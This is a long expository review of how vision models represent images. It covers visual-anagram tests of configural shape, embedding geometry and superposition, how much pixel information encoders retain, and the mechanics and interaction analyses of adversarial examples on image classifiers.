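ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 have similar architectures and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't show which relationships a model uses. This fits the earlier finding that a vision transformer lost little ImageNet accuracy without information about patch positions.

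Requiring a model to name both pictures correctly makes the differences between models look larger. If a model's successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 23.6% would mean it named about 49% of single pictures correctly, and 77.8% would mean about 88%. The successes probably aren't independent, since a model can get one picture right from the pieces alone if they look slightly more like one animal than the other.

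The human baseline comes from people who saw each of the 144 pictures for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose from nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a line on their chart but don't state its value.

Rearranging the pieces changes what lies on either side of each join, so a network might recognise the animals from these borders alone. BagNet's low score rules this out, because its windows cover the borders and yet none of its three versions solved more than four pairs. A network with somewhat larger windows could still recognise an animal from a medium-sized part, such as a face spread over two pieces, without using the whole body.

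### How much can painted animals show?

One diffusion model made all the pictures, with instructions to paint each animal in black on a grey background. A network trained mostly on photographs may find such paintings hard for reasons unrelated to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models could name single pictures from the pairs, so the style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it. The pictures also cover only nine kinds of animal, which leaves out tools, vehicles, buildings and other objects whose parts fit together differently.

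The scoring method adds some uncertainty. Most of the models produce scores for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Doshi and colleagues grouped the relevant classes and gave each animal the highest score in its group. The lizard group has eleven classes and the frog group only three, which gives "lizard" more chances to get the highest score. For SigLIP, they compared each picture with written category names. Part of SigLIP's lead over ViT-B/16 could come from this difference in scoring, but DINOv2 was scored through ImageNet classes and still solved 44 pairs.

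A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new scores, so the small number of pairs in the original test was evidently not a serious problem. The repeated test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for photographs.

### Which patches need to exchange information?

Doshi and colleagues measured the effect of blocking attention between particular patches in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps, counting horizontal and vertical moves. In the reverse test, each patch could attend only to patches farther away. The extra token that stands for the whole image could still attend to every patch.

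Restricting patches to their near neighbours in the middle layers lowered the score sharply. The same restriction in early and late layers lowered it much less. Blocking the near neighbours instead had little or no effect. The restriction to neighbours also made less difference in ViT-B/16, which solved far fewer pairs.

Patch sizes help explain this. An area reaching two patches in each direction is 70 pixels across, while each anagram piece is 64 pixels wide. Nearby patches therefore mostly belong to the same piece or the one beside it, so the network needs information from farther away to work out how the pieces fit together. The studies that found weak middle-order interactions compared only nearby patches, so they would probably have missed much of this.

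The two restrictions differ in how many patches they remove, as well as in how far away those patches are. Only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Limiting attention to these 13 removes about 95% of the patches, while blocking them removes about 5%. Some of the damage from the first restriction may come from losing so many patches. A fairer test would compare attention limited to 13 near patches with attention limited to 13 distant ones.

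The evidence that the middle layers matter is stronger, because the same restriction did more damage at some depths than at others. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention across runs of consecutive layers in four sizes of DINOv2, the middle layers again contributed most to the final representation. *When Models See Wholes* (2026), a later conference abstract by the same researchers, reports that high-scoring models keep precise information about patch positions into their deeper layers, while attention adds context from distant patches.

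Another test, which also works on networks without attention, compared the representations of different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more similar than two wolves made from different pieces. In the late layers, the two wolves were more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces made almost no difference. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, the pictures made from the same pieces remained the most similar even in the last layer.

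How a transformer encodes position also matters. Versions of ViT-B/16 with rotary embeddings, which make attention scores depend on the offset between two patches, scored 51.4%, more than twice the score of the standard version, which uses learned position embeddings. These models also learned from class labels, so training on labels doesn't prevent a network from using arrangement. Still, Doshi and colleagues think the training objective is the main cause of high scores. DINOv2 learns to match its output for a small crop of a picture to a second network's output for a larger crop, which rewards it for relating parts to wholes. That explanation is plausible, but the 86 models also differ in training data and architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective.

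### Why a higher shape bias can leave the score unchanged

Training on stylised pictures greatly increased the shape bias of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but had little or no effect on their Configural Shape Scores. Adversarial training uses pictures altered to mislead the network. Across ten versions of ResNet-50, shape bias rose with the size of these alterations, while the Configural Shape Score stayed about the same.

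These findings are compatible because shape bias is a ratio, which can rise when a network uses texture less, even if it doesn't use shape any better. Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict pictures, and its answer matches the shape in 20, the texture in 60 and neither in 20. Its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. After training that makes texture unreliable, its answer might match the shape in 20, the texture in 5 and neither in 75. Its shape bias is now 20/(20 + 5), or 80%, although it recognises the same number of shapes as before.

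Doshi and colleagues use a corrected version of the measure that also takes overall accuracy into account:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}}\times\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}.$$

In the example, this rises from 0.22 to 0.40, so the correction reduces the problem without removing it.

Changing only the test pictures can also raise shape bias. When Doshi and colleagues used cue-conflict pictures with no texture in the background, the corrected shape bias rose substantially across the 86 models, by about as much as it did with stylised training. They also estimated which parts of a picture most influenced the stylised ResNet-50, and these were often small, richly textured fragments rather than the whole object.

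Adversarial training may work in a similar way. If it makes a network less sensitive to faint, fine detail, the network will rely on texture for fewer of its answers. It can then identify a cat from the outline of an ear. That counts as using shape in a cue-conflict picture, but it doesn't require the network to relate the ear to the legs. Doshi and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

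The two measures still overlap, with a correlation of 0.64 across all 86 models. The Configural Shape Score better predicted how much a model relies on the object rather than its background (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias) and how well it resists visual noise (0.81 compared with 0.62). But many of the models are different sizes or versions of the same few designs, so these correlations rest on fewer than 86 independent cases.

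## How is an image laid out in the model's high-dimensional space?

In the late layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures of wolves were closer together in the model's representation than pictures of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. A program that searches or labels pictures usually uses only these positions, so pixel values affect its answer only by determining where the picture is placed.

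### One photograph, layer by layer

CLIP ViT-L/14 is a widely used image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors for other programs. A photograph 224 pixels on a side enters it as 150,528 values. The encoder cuts it into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns the 588 values of each patch into a token. In the last layer each token has 1,024 numbers, according to *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage* (2026), so the patches together have 262,144 numbers, more than the original photograph. The encoder also has an extra token that represents the whole picture. It makes the embedding from this token alone, using a final matrix to reduce the 1,024 numbers to 768.

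An image's nearest neighbours can change with depth in the network. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, searched 100,000 pictures for the nine closest to a photograph of a sporting dog, at three depths in each of four other networks. In the second layer, all the neighbours had green natural backgrounds, often a lawn. In the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the dog. Near the end, three of the networks returned only dogs, often of the same breed, and the background mattered less. The neighbours in ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, included dogs on logs and wooden floorboards, even though a dog on floorboards and a dog on grass have very different pixel values.

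The fourth network, iGPT, learned to predict the next pixel of a picture from the earlier ones. Images that were neighbours in its late layers had no clear subject in common.

### Similarity as an angle

Mahaut and Baroni ranked the neighbours by cosine similarity, the usual measure for embeddings. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, although the second is twice as long. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

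The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different networks. If every embedding has length 1 and half of its squared length comes from a component that all pictures share, two unrelated pictures will have a cosine of about 0.5. Real embeddings crowd into part of the space, some more than others. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that this crowding inflates a score that rates how interpretable a feature is by how similar the pictures that activate it are. Rankings within one network, like those for the dog, avoid most of this problem.

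### What captions do to the layout

CLIP learned its layout from photographs with captions. A second network turns each caption into a vector of the same length as the image embedding. At each training step, the program takes a batch of photographs and computes the cosine $c_{ik}$ between photograph $i$ and every caption $k$ in the batch. It then converts these into the probability that the photograph belongs to its own caption,

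$$p_i=\frac{e^{s\,c_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s\,c_{ik}}},$$

where $s$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability, and does the same in the other direction, from each caption to the photographs.

With $s=100$ and three captions, a photograph might have a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 and 0.20 with the others. The right caption then has a probability of 99.3%. The vectors of a matching photograph and caption therefore don't have to point in nearly the same direction, as long as they are closer than those of mismatched pairs. SigLIP uses a variant that classifies each photograph-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

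Training moves each photograph towards its caption, and this formula never compares two photographs with each other. A bright photograph of a golden retriever and a dark one end up close together because their captions are similar. Captions rarely mention exact brightness, so representing it helps the network little, but the formula doesn't penalize it either.

Captions often mention colour. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tested how well CLIP finds the right object in a picture when the text names one of the object's attributes. CLIP did best with colour, followed by shape and material, and worst with size and position, such as left or right. This counts against the idea that networks rely more on arrangement than on colour, though it may mostly reflect which words help to tell photographs apart.

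### Nearly identical pictures, far apart

Two pictures can also be almost identical in their pixel values and far apart in the representation. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, produced such pairs for CLIP and for ImageBind, a network that builds on it. They started with one photograph $x_0$, chose a second one $x_{tg}$ as a target, and adjusted the pixels of the first in many small steps to reduce

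$$\tfrac12\,\|f(x_0+\Delta x)-f(x_{tg})\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the embedding. The adjusted picture looked the same as the original to a person, and Salman and colleagues had to multiply the differences by 50 to make them visible in print. Its embedding, however, was now very different from the original's and nearly the same as the target's. ImageBind also gave it the same class as the target.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found the same weakness in ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers. Both studies show that closeness in the representation doesn't guarantee a similar subject. Because the researchers constructed the pairs, the studies don't show how often two natural photographs would mislead a network this way.

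Part of the explanation is that the input contains far more numbers than the embedding. For a small enough change, the network behaves almost like a linear map, and a linear map from 150,528 numbers to 768 has at least 149,760 independent directions in which the input can change without changing the output. In some of the remaining directions, the embedding changes very quickly.

### Features as directions

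Closeness tells us which pictures the network groups together, but not what it has recorded about each one. The most common hypothesis is that a representation $h$ is a sum of features, each with its own direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as

$$h\approx\sum_j a_j\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $a_j$ is the feature's strength in this picture. The dog photograph might have a large strength for fur, a smaller one for grass and zero for wheels.

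If the hypothesis is right, two pictures that differ only in one feature, by an amount $k$, should have representations that differ by $k\,v_j$, whatever else the pictures contain. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction for colour in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs, recorded SigLIP 2's patch features before and after, and looked for a single matrix that turned one set into the other. They required the matrix to preserve lengths and angles and to undo itself when applied twice, as a channel swap does.

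Allakhverdov and colleagues then applied this matrix to the features of new photographs and used a separately trained decoder to turn the results back into pictures. These looked almost the same as pictures decoded after making the swap in the pixels instead. Even without the two requirements, the best matrix mostly left directions unchanged or reversed them. So the difference between red and blue seems to lie along directions that are the same for every picture, although the researchers judged the decoded pictures largely by eye.

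Evidence from the weights also supports this. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weight matrices of CLIP's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) into directions and matches these with phrases. In one head in a late layer, the leading directions all matched colour phrases, such as "royal purple" and "prussian blue".

Sparse autoencoders can look for many more directions at once. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one with 32,000 directions on tokens from DINOv2-B. Each token has 768 numbers, so there were about 42 directions per dimension. Using about eight directions per token, the autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the tokens. Some directions were nearly exact opposites, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, so a single line can hold two contrasting features.

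Many of the directions that matter most for naming an object are active everywhere in the image except on the object itself. The model's representation of a background patch therefore contains information about the object that could not have come from the patch's own pixels.

### Why thousands of directions fit

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. It has room for far more if they can be slightly off. Take one direction of length 1 and a second at random. The squares of the second direction's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/768, and the typical cosine between the two directions is

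$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}}\approx 0.036.$$

This corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. A set of 32,000 random directions contains about 512 million pairs, and only about a dozen of them would have a cosine above 0.2 or below -0.2. The number of directions that can all be perpendicular to each other within a given tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap but still let the network recover each feature's approximate strength. To read feature $j$, a later layer can multiply the representation by the feature's direction, which gives

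$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference from all the other active features.

Suppose 100 other features are active at a strength of 0.5 each. A typical one adds or subtracts 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.018. If the signs are random, most of these contributions cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{100}\times0.018=0.18$. A feature with a strength of 1 would then usually read as something between 0.8 and 1.2, and an absent one as something between −0.2 and 0.2, so the network could still tell them apart. With seven others active, as in Fel and colleagues' dictionary, the interference would be only about 0.05. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can also use negative biases to remove small false readings. (If all 100 contributions had the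 same sign, they would add up to 1.8, which is one proposed explanation of adversarial examples.)

### How well real encoders fit this picture

ResNet-18 computes scores for the thousand ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues give this as a clear case of superposition, since a thousand directions can't all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. Strictly, it shows only that the directions for reading out the classes overlap. Many of the classes are dog breeds, whose scores the network could build from a smaller number of shared features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can directly measure how much superposition a real network has, because that would require knowing its true features.

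Fel and colleagues also found that DINOv2's directions are spread out less evenly than random ones would be. More pairs overlap strongly, and the directions are concentrated in a smaller part of the space. Not every feature is sparse either, since three features, which indicate whether a patch lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture, were active across the entire dataset. Interference between related features may therefore be much stronger than calculated for random directions. For example, if the directions for two features, perhaps two breeds of spaniel, had a cosine of 0.3, one feature with a strength of 0.5 would by itself add 0.15 of interference to the other.

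Fel and colleagues propose an alternative in which a token is a sum of several mixtures, each of a few landmarks. One mixture might place the token near "rabbit" among the animals, and another near "brown" among the colours. Attention produces weighted averages and adds them up, so a transformer would readily produce this kind of layout. Under this proposal, a feature is a bounded region around a landmark, and moving far enough in one direction would leave the range of real pictures. The proposal fits their observations, but they present it as a hypothesis.

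Some of the structure may also come from their autoencoder, which requires each direction to be an average of real activations. If the activations crowd together, the directions will tend to as well. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), giving some features more weight in an autoencoder's training made the resulting features of a ResNet-18 pick out single classes more consistently, even though the network itself hadn't changed. There is good evidence that many visual properties correspond to directions, but a list of 32,000 directions is one approximate description among several.

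### How much of the raw picture survives

A network can recognise objects without discarding properties such as colour and texture. Mahaut and Baroni ranked pictures by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness, and took 100 pictures from the top, middle and bottom of each ranking, which made nine groups. In the early layers of all four networks they tested, more than 48% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it, compared with 15.2% by chance. The share fell considerably in the late layers of the two networks trained on class labels. It stayed high in iGPT and in DINOv2, which also grouped pictures well by subject.

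Edge density and texture depend on comparisons between neighbouring pixels. Colour warmth is closer to a raw value because it is an average over the picture, regardless of how the pixels are arranged. None of the three is a measure of absolute brightness, but Fel and colleagues found features for a scene's illumination in DINOv2, in extra tokens that don't belong to any patch.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, showed eleven encoders 330 standard colours, as flat patches and as shaded spheres. At successive depths in each encoder, they checked whether the distances between the colours matched a model of how people name them. In the encoders trained on captions, the match was high at the start and declined steadily with depth. Only the two masked autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding hidden parts of a picture, kept the match to the end. In the final embeddings, the correlation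 for the spheres was 0.67 for both masked autoencoders and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the other nine encoders. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so Igali and Shamoi don't claim that the training objective alone caused the difference.

A second experiment helps to reconcile these results with CLIP's skill at finding objects by colour. Igali and Shamoi trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a frozen representation, to name the colours in photographs. With caption-trained encoders, the probes were 12 to 14 points better on the main object than on the background, while the gap was 2 points or less with the masked autoencoders. Captions such as "a brown dog" reward an encoder for attaching a colour name to an object, which doesn't require it to keep exact shades or background colours.

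A probe's success at naming an object's colour doesn't prove that the model's representation still contains the pixels' own colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained probes to name the usual colour of an object, such as yellow for a banana, and tested them on kinds of object the probes had never seen. For DINOv2-B, accuracy was 77.0% with colour photographs and 48.6% with grey ones. Evening out the brightness levels of the grey photographs lowered accuracy to 43.8%, compared with about 14% for always guessing the most common colour.

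In a related test on five encoders, Chen and colleagues converted pictures of objects in the wrong colours to grey. The probes could no longer detect the wrong colour but could still detect the object's usual one. The encoders evidently represented something about the object that goes with a certain colour, perhaps its material or type. Part of what looks like a stored pixel value is therefore an inference from the rest of the picture. The drop from 77.0% to 48.6% shows that visible colour still contributed a great deal.

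Rebuilding the whole picture is a more demanding test of a representation. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained decoders on 115,000 photographs to recover the pixels from an encoder's patch features. SigLIP 2's features allowed better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four picture sizes tested. SigLIP 2 is also trained to write captions, predict masked parts of a picture and match a second network's output, but its training captions cover more languages too, so the added tasks may not be the only reason for the difference. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports faithful reconstructions from early and middle layers of VGG19, an older convolutional network, even after substantial changes to the activations.

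These experiments show that patch features retain a lot of visual detail, but they are weaker evidence that the features retain exact pixel values. Allakhverdov and colleagues scored a reconstruction by how close its embedding was to the original's, and that score could stay high even if the whole picture came out slightly too dark. At 224 by 224 pixels, the patch features also contain exactly as many numbers as the picture, so the encoder didn't have to compress anything.

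The single final vector holds much less information about the image. Engstrom and colleagues started from one photograph and altered it to match the final vector of a second photograph. With ordinary networks, the result often still looked like the first photograph. Many pictures share nearly the same vector, so a decoder that returns a convincing photograph must rely partly on patterns learned from its training photographs.

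### Networks that have to reproduce the pixels

Many image generators work on a compressed version of a picture, which an autoencoder produces and later turns back into pixels. In the first Stable Diffusion models, the autoencoder reduces a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 values to 16,384. Its training penalises differences between the original and the restored picture, so it would do badly if it discarded overall brightness, as would a masked autoencoder. CLIP could discard brightness without being penalised, as long as the photograph still matched its caption.

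The claim that networks represent relationships instead of pixel values therefore fits the final embeddings of classifiers and caption-trained encoders much better than it fits these autoencoders. The masked autoencoders and iGPT support this contrast, since they also learned to predict pixels and kept more low-level information in their late layers than the classifiers did. But a generator's autoencoder also depends on relationships. It can encode an image in 48 times fewer numbers only because neighbouring pixels have so much in common, and it uses what they share to recover the pixel values.

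## How can a change too small to see alter the answer?

Two photographs can look the same to a person and still have very different embeddings, and a classifier can label them differently. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this in 2013, when they found an adversarial example for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. With AlexNet, they changed randomly chosen photographs by an average of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps. In the examples they show, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

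Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones, even when they were larger, so the size of a change doesn't explain the damage. One network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits classified all its training pictures correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made it get every one wrong. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the pictures.

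### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a plain weighted sum is vulnerable to tiny changes if it has enough inputs. They attributed the vulnerability of deep networks mainly to near-linear behavior, rather than to the extreme non-linearity usually suspected at the time.

Consider a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the pixel values. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Suppose that each of the 150,528 weights is either $+m$ or $-m$, and that each pixel value may change by 1/255, a single brightness step. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by

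$$150{,}528\times\frac{m}{255}\approx 590m.$$

If the signs are random, most of the products cancel, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{m}{255}\approx 1.5m.$$

The matched perturbation is therefore about 388 times as effective as the random one, a factor equal to the square root of 150,528. Yet both change every value by one step and have a Euclidean length of about 1.5, so they are the same size by both of the usual measures.

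| Change to the picture | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| Every value by one step, all signs matched to the weights | 590m |
| Every value by one step, 51% of signs matched | about 12m |
| Every value by one step, random signs | typically 1.5m |
| A single value from 0 to 1 | m |

Even a poor guess at the pattern helps. Getting 51% of the signs right produces a shift about eight times as large as random signs typically do.

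The same square root appears in a more general result for linear classifiers from *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). An attacker who can use only $k$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$, but can combine them in the best possible way, needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as an attacker who can use every direction. In our input space, this factor is 388 for a single random direction but only 10 for 1% of the directions, so a mostly random perturbation that changes the answer may still be too faint to see.

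High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier easy to fool, though, because a shift of 590m matters only if the scores of the two classes are close enough. If the average pictures of two classes differed by ten brightness steps in every value, in the direction of the weights, a one-step change would cover only a tenth of the gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes an artificial task in which the class averages are only 0.2 apart. For any linear classifier that makes no errors on this task, the average distance from a picture to the nearest misclassified one is at most 0.1. With 2,500 pixel values, the classifier in the example could withstand random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation.

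### How gradients reveal the pattern

A linear classifier's weights show directly which pixel values to raise and which to lower. A deep network's weights don't, because its layers combine the pixels repeatedly, but its gradient shows this for each picture. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error would change if that value rose slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, so anyone who has the network can compute all 150,528 rates at once.

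These rates hold exactly only for very small changes. They stay useful for somewhat larger ones because ReLU either passes on a weighted sum unchanged or replaces it with zero. In a network built from such units, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values until some unit crosses its threshold, and the gradient gives the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues changed InceptionV1's answer for an ImageNet photograph by shifting each pixel value by the equivalent of one brightness step, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction.

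Attacks that recalculate the gradient after each of several small changes are stronger. Sumiyasu and colleagues ran one against each network on 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly. With a limit of one brightness step, the attack fooled ResNet-18 on 99.6% of the photographs and the transformer Swin-T on 93.7%. With a limit of a quarter of a step, it still succeeded on 65.2% and 54.5%, although an ordinary image file couldn't store such small differences.

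Training on random noise also does little to protect a network from an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel. When they then attacked it with changes of the same size, it got 86.2% of the pictures wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error of a similar network to 17.9%. Random noise is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so noisy training pictures rarely contain the harmful combination of changes.

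### Does an attack need pixels to interact?

Adversarial attacks can fool even linear classifiers, in which the effect of one pixel's value on the scores never depends on another pixel's value. The common claim that these attacks exploit relationships between pixels is therefore not always true if "relationship" means interaction.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of that pixel's weight. These changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On all ten digits, the same limit gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%, compared with 89.4% for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled three linear classifiers with average changes of 0.062 to 0.14. By that measure, the linear classifiers were easy to fool but no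 more fragile than the deeper networks.

An attack can work even on a classifier that doesn't compare pixels. A program that tells day from night by average brightness gives every pixel value a positive weight. Because all the weights are positive, raising every value by one step moves the score as far as any one-step change can. That could be enough to change the answer for a photograph taken at dusk.

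Some attacks instead make large changes to a few pixels, or even to one. In the linear example, moving 590 values across the full range from 0 to 1, in the right directions, has the same effect as the matched one-step change to all 150,528 values. Those 590 values make up about 197 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, and fewer would be enough if their weights were larger than average.

Some attacks change a model's answer by altering only a few pixels, so a faint pattern across the whole picture isn't necessary, but these attacks may still depend on interactions between pixels. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which the effect of changing a single pixel depended mainly on the pixels around it. In a linear classifier, the same change would shift the score by the same amount whatever the surrounding pixels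 were.

### What attacks do to interactions

So attacks can work without interactions, but attacks on deep networks might still use them. The main evidence that they do comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of six convolutional networks: three sizes of ResNet, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. Their attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in repeated small steps, guided by the gradient, while keeping the total change within a limit. They set the limit at 32/255, eight times the usual value for ImageNet. They also adjusted the perturbations to have a similar effect on the class scores, so some may have been smaller than the limit.

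They then compared the interactions between patches in the original and attacked pictures. In the ordinary ResNet-18, interactions fell only slightly when fewer than half of the other patches were visible. With 95% visible, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059, so pairs of patches that had together slightly favoured the right class now counted against it. High-order interactions in favour of the wrong class rose.

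An interaction at 95% visibility has about a twentieth of the weight in the output that it would have with no other patches visible (order 0). The drop of 0.069 therefore affects the output as much as a drop of about 0.0035 at order 0. Ren and colleagues found that attacks on the ordinary networks mainly affected high-order interactions, even after applying these weights.

However, the way they measured this favours the result. When 5% of the patches are visible, only about 5% of the perturbation is visible too, so low-order interactions may barely change because masking removes most of the attack. Ren and colleagues give a similar theoretical explanation, that high-order interactions depend on more of the surrounding picture and therefore on more of the perturbation. A fairer comparison would keep the total strength of the visible perturbation the same at every order.

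They also set aside the separate effects of single patches because each one is usually small. This is risky because, as in the linear argument, small effects can add up. In a picture with 256 patches, a change of 0.03 in each separate effect would add up to about 8, the size of the change in class scores they aimed for.

Another problem is that Ren and colleagues measured the output as the logarithm of the right class's probability, and on this scale even a linear classifier has interactions. Suppose two patches each add 2 to the log odds of the right class, and the rest of the picture contributes 4. The interaction between the patches is then about −0.01 on the log-probability scale. If an attack lowers the rest of the picture's contribution to −2, the interaction becomes −0.87, although the classifier still only adds up evidence. The distortion would be much smaller with many patches that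 each contribute little, so it may explain only part of the measured drop.

Sumiyasu and colleagues' follow-up partly answers this objection. They measured interactions using log odds. A linear classifier with two classes has no interactions on that scale, although one with a thousand classes could still have some. They attacked 50 photographs with a limit of 16/255. In ResNet-18, the joint effects became strongly negative when at least 80% of the other patches were visible, and AlexNet did the same. Ordinary photographs that ResNet-18 got wrong didn't show this shift, so a wrong answer alone doesn't produce it.

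The transformers behaved differently. In Swin-T, the joint effects shifted only slightly towards negative values, and at middle and high orders they were spread almost evenly across positive and negative values. DeiT-Ti showed nearly the same pattern. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest this may explain why Swin-T is harder to fool than ResNet-18. But in their separate test on 1,000 photographs, an attack with the same limit fooled both networks every time. An attack can evidently succeed without a consistent fall in high-order interactions, though large positive and negative effects may cancel out in the average.

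High-order interactions can also change without an attack. When the networks misclassified photographs altered by heavy fog, the low-order interactions were weaker and the high-order ones moderately stronger. Random noise had a similar effect in three of the four networks.

Ren and colleagues also tried to undo attacks by breaking up the high-order interactions. They replaced a random 30% of the pixels in each adversarial example with the average of their surroundings, and the ordinary ResNet-18 then classified 44.1% of the pictures correctly. When they instead masked one large square covering a quarter of the picture, it classified only 7.1% correctly. These results fit their explanation, but they could also arise if the pixel changes had separate effects that added up. Each attack had stopped as soon as it succeeded, so removing a modest part of the perturbation might be enough to restore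 the answer. A large square may also cover the object, while scattered replacements leave it recognisable.

### Networks trained on adversarial examples

In adversarially trained networks, attacks still reduced high-order interactions, but less than in ordinary networks, and low- and middle-order interactions accounted for more of the attacks' effect.

Ren and colleagues connect this to how consistently two patches work together. For each pair, they averaged the joint effect across contexts, then divided the size of that average by the average size of the effect. If the joint effect is +1 in three contexts and −1 in a fourth, the average is 0.5 and the average size is 1, so the ratio is 0.5. A pair that always supports the same class has a ratio of 1. The adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low orders.

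They think these networks learn small patterns that clearly belong to one class, so an attacker has difficulty assembling a bicycle from patterns that the network firmly associates with a peacock. They didn't test this by changing the patterns directly. The networks that Deng and colleagues trained to favour low orders withstood attacks better, but only on tabular data.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training teaches networks more about local shapes than about the shape of the whole object. This agrees with the visual-anagram test, in which stronger adversarial training raised shape bias but left the score for recognising whole arrangements about the same.

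### Do the changed pixels work together?

Interactions between parts of a perturbation are different from interactions between parts of a picture. To measure interactions within a perturbation, Wang, Lin and colleagues, from the same research group as Ren, applied some of the changes and left the remaining pixels at their original values, which avoids filling the picture with grey patches. They recorded how far the wrong class's score exceeded the right one's before converting scores to probabilities. A linear classifier would therefore have no interactions on this scale.

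Researchers grouped neighbouring changes that interacted strongly in three sizes of ResNet. The groups didn't match parts of the picture a person would recognise. In one portrait, a single group covered the neck, hair and other areas. In the ordinary networks, 56% to 69% of the groups lay mainly on the object, compared with 79% to 90% in the adversarially trained ones. But the method first selects the strongest fifth of the interactions it measures, so it would form groups even if all the interactions were weak.

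Wang and colleagues also compared how much an attack changed each region of a picture with how important that region was to the attack. The two were similar when the attack kept the Euclidean length of the overall change small, but usually differed when it limited the largest change to any one value. In one portrait, an attack of the second kind spread its changes evenly over the picture, but the changes to the face mattered most. A weighted sum could behave the same way, since equal changes have more effect where the weights are larger.

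For a small perturbation, the separate and joint effects can be written as two terms:

$$\text{Loss}(x+\delta)-\text{Loss}(x)\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

$g$ is the gradient, and $g\cdot\delta$ is the sum that the linear argument describes. The table $H$ shows how the gradient for each pixel value changes when another value changes. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that under this approximation $\delta^\top H\delta$ equals the sum of the interactions between the changes, counting each pair in both orders and including each change's effect on itself.

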